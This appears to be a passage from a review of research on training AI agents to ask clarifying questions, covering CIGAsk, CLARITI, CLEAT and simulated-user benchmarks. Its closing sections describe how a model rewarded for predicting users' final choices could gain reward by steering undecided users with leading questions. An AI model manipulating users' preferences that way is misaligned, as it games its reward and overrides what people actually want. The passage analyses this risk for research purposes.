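A model can also fail by asking good questions at the wrong times. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) addresses this with CIGAsk, a method that uses separate rewards for how and when to ask. In one example, a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" from a table with figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asks for more context, receives only a rewording of the question, and answers incorrectly. The trained model asks which period the user means and answers correctly.

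The reward for how to ask is

log P(correct answer, given the user's reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80%, the reward before scaling is ln 4, or about 1.4. A frozen copy of the model calculates this reward. When the researchers instead used the model being trained, so that the standard changed as the model learned, the final answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

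The reward for deciding when to ask depends on labels that mark each request as ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one. It gets no bonus for answering a clear request directly.

The table shows the effect of each reward on questions about financial tables and text. All four versions also had a reward for the final answer. The answer score, F1, measures word overlap with the correct answer.

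| Extra rewards | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| How and when | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| How only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| When only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

Prompting alone did much worse. When a prompt let the model decide whether to ask, the model scored 0.481 and asked about clear requests more often than about ambiguous ones.

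CIGAsk still asks too much in this test. About 16% of the requests in this data set are ambiguous, so in 100 requests, the model would ask for clarification on roughly 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. Around 60% of its questions would therefore be unnecessary. The same method worked much better on another model, Gemma 2 9B, which asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and 3.1% of clear ones. Each figure comes from a single training run, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the model.

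### Questions that people can answer

Bıyık and colleagues found that a robot learns more from questions its owner can answer reliably. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) applied the same principle to software. Their 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, reads an incomplete bug report and asks all its questions before a separate agent starts work.

They first removed different kinds of information from bug reports to see which the agent needed. Error messages had the strongest association with success, followed by details of how to write the fix, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. They then looked at which questions users could answer, counting a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Most users can share the record of a crash, for example, but few can describe the order in which a program's internal parts run.

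CLARITI's reward has four equal parts. Questions should ask for something the bug report doesn't already contain, be specific to the bug, be answerable, and concern the kinds of information that matter most. A set of questions that scores too low on one part gets nothing for the later parts. This stops the model from earning a high score for answerability by asking about things the user has already said.

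The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 shortened reports, with GPT-5 playing the user.

| Questions from | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI, trained without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI, trained without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| Nobody, but with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

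CLARITI leads GPT-5 by only three bugs, so the two are effectively tied, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. Of its questions, 26.4% were about errors, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's. Only about 37% of each model's questions met the researchers' standard for answerable questions, so a user would be unable to answer, or would have already answered, roughly two in three.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude from the fourth row that unanswerable questions harm the agent. That may be true, but removing the answerability reward reduced the share of answerable questions only from 37% to 34%. The smaller GPT-5 Nano's questions were also answerable 34% of the time, and with them the agent fixed 29.6% of the bugs. The large drop to 24.4% therefore probably has other causes too.

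### Questions that change the action

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a choice between two flights to show why information gain can be the wrong target when an assistant decides what to ask, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had also argued. The flights are on the same airline but arrive at different times. Asking which airlines the user likes may reveal a lot about them, but it can't affect the choice, whereas asking when they need to arrive can.

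CLEAT measures the value of a question by experiment. It pauses a simulated conversation and continues it several times from the same point, with the same hidden goal. In some continuations the agent first asks the question being tested, while in others it proceeds as usual and may still ask questions of its own.

value of asking = average result after asking − average result after carrying on

A small controller learns to predict this difference. In use, it asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero.

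The classical value of information assumes that an agent makes the best possible use of an answer, but real agents don't. If an agent books the right trip 50% of the time without an answer and 80% with it, the question is worth 0.3. If training raises the success rate without an answer to 75%, the question is worth only 0.05. An agent that misreads answers may even do worse after asking. CLEAT therefore keeps measuring these values while it trains the agent. When updates to the controller stopped early, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

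With a model of 4 billion parameters, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. In travel planning it scored 63.7%, against 50.5% for the next best method. Some of its other leads, such as 24.9% against 24.2% in telecoms support, were within the variation between training runs. The researchers also tried estimated information gain as a way to decide which questions to explore during training. This did worse than CLEAT's measure in all six settings they tested. On the airline and telecoms tasks, it did worse than no guidance, possibly because informative questions used up turns the agent needed for the task.

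CLEAT takes the user's time into account only when the benchmark does, so in other settings it will ask a question even if the benefit is almost zero. It also chooses what to ask about from a list that a fixed component prepares, so its questions are somewhat less flexible than open-ended ones.

Deng's clarifier and CIGAsk decide whether to ask without calculating probabilities for the user's possible goals. If a developer moves them to a job where mistakes are ten times as harmful, they need more training or new instructions to take this into account. With Dong's method, the developer changes one number. CLEAT is partly adjustable, because a developer can compare its predicted value with a new penalty for asking, but the penalty for a mistake is built into its training.

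### Users who know exactly what they want

Real people answered the questions from GATE and OPEN. CIGAsk, CLEAT and the clarifier were trained with language models playing the user. CLARITI's training needed no answers, because another model judged its questions. But all four were tested with simulated users that could see the full goal or the complete report, while a real person may have closed the error message or never decided what they wanted.

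The quality of the simulated user affects what a model learns. CIGAsk used GPT-4o to simulate the user. When Li, Wu and Meng replaced it with a 7-billion-parameter model, the answer score hardly changed, but with a 3-billion-parameter model it fell from 0.795 to 0.677. In eight checked cases, the 7-billion model's answers matched the intended meaning every time, while the 3-billion model's did so only once. Confused human users might weaken the training in the same way.

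*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, the benchmark that Deng's group used. The same agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Simulated users tended to give all the details at once and to stay polite when the agent made mistakes. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages as a simulated user were short, compared with 29% of people's. The people were role-playing from written instructions, so they knew their goals too. The gap may well be wider for customers who are still deciding what they want.

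The benchmark's automatic scoring is also a problem. The human participants judged that 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded. A clarifier that raises the automatic score may therefore not make customers any happier.

Simulated users also represent some people better than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

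Robot learning methods assumed that people sometimes give wrong answers, and used the Boltzmann formula to decide how much weight to give each reply. But if a language model learns to ask clarifying questions from users who are always right, its training gives it little incentive to check a surprising answer.

Some newer tests simulate users who are harder to work with. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) presents Drift-Bench++, in which the simulated user may misdescribe the goal and has limited patience. Each question uses up some of that patience, and a rejected proposal uses up more. When too little remains for another question, the agent has to act on what it knows. Better interaction helped the agents, but they still did far worse than with perfect communication.

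### When a question changes the preference

When we use information gain to choose questions, we assume that a question reveals a goal without changing it. Suppose a traveller has no preference about seats, and an assistant asks, "Would you like an aisle seat, as most people do?" The traveller says yes and later chooses the aisle. If the assistant were rewarded for predicting the user's final choice, it would earn the reward here, even though its question may have created the preference.

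Li and colleagues looked for this effect in GATE by comparing the judgements of people GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had only written a description, and found no shift. This is reassuring about large effects in short conversations, but each group had only 20 to 30 people for each subject, so the study could easily have missed a shift of ten percentage points on a single question. Comparing groups also hides changes in opposite directions, because they can cancel out. The questions did have some influence, since participants reported that they raised considerations they hadn't thought of, but raising such considerations is often a good reason to ask.

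Deng's method and CIGAsk fix the goal before the conversation starts, so a model can't get a reward by asking leading questions that change it. The models therefore don't learn to manipulate users this way, but they don't learn to avoid it either. The danger would be greater if developers trained on real conversations and treated the user's final choice as the correct answer, because a model could then raise its score by steering undecided users towards predictable choices.

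In Drift-Bench++, when the agent's question touches on a certain topic, the simulated user may adopt a different goal without saying so, and the agent has to find out by asking again. This tests whether agents notice a change, but it can't show how often questions change real users' goals, because the researchers set the probabilities.

A developer could measure the effect more directly by asking some people a leading question and others a neutral version, and recording their choices before and after. If travellers choose the aisle only after the leading version, the wording had an effect. They may have remembered that they like to stretch their legs, or they may have been persuaded to choose something they don't care about. Their choices alone don't show which, as with the rater who picks flattering answers.
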